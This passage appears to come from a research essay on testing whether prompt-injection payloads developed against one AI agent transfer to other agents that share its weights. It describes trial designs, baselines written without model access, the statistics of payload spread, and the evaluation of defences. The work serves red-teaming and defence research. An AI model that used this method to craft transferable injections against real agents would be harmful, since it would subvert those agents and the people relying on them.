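A better test would start with, say, ten agents that run on identical weights but have different instructions, tools and harnesses. A tester develops payloads against one agent with a fixed number of queries, then runs them unchanged in new trials on all ten. The new trials on the original agent give a fair baseline for transfer. The tester can use a harmless goal that every agent can carry out, such as calling a dummy tool. Repeating the process with a different starting agent each time shows whether some agents are better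 practice targets than others.

The test also needs comparison payloads written without any access to the model. If these also work 10% of the time on the unseen agents, practising on a copy gained the attacker nothing. One group of testers could use its queries on matched prompts before writing payloads, while another uses the same number on trial and error, to show whether measuring response tendencies helps. Running all the payloads on a second set of agents, with the same harnesses but a different model, would show how much their success depends on the shared weights.

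As with the wordings of a cue, testing many payloads is more useful than repeating a few of them many times. Leong's tests of GPT-4.1-mini imply a 30-point spread between payloads. With that spread, the standard error is at least 7 points for 20 payloads and at least 3 points for 100.

Defences should be tested in the same way. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many defences that first looked effective later proved weak on other datasets and attacks. A tester should therefore be able to revise payloads against one defended agent before trying them on the rest. The results should list each agent separately, because an average can hide large differences between them.
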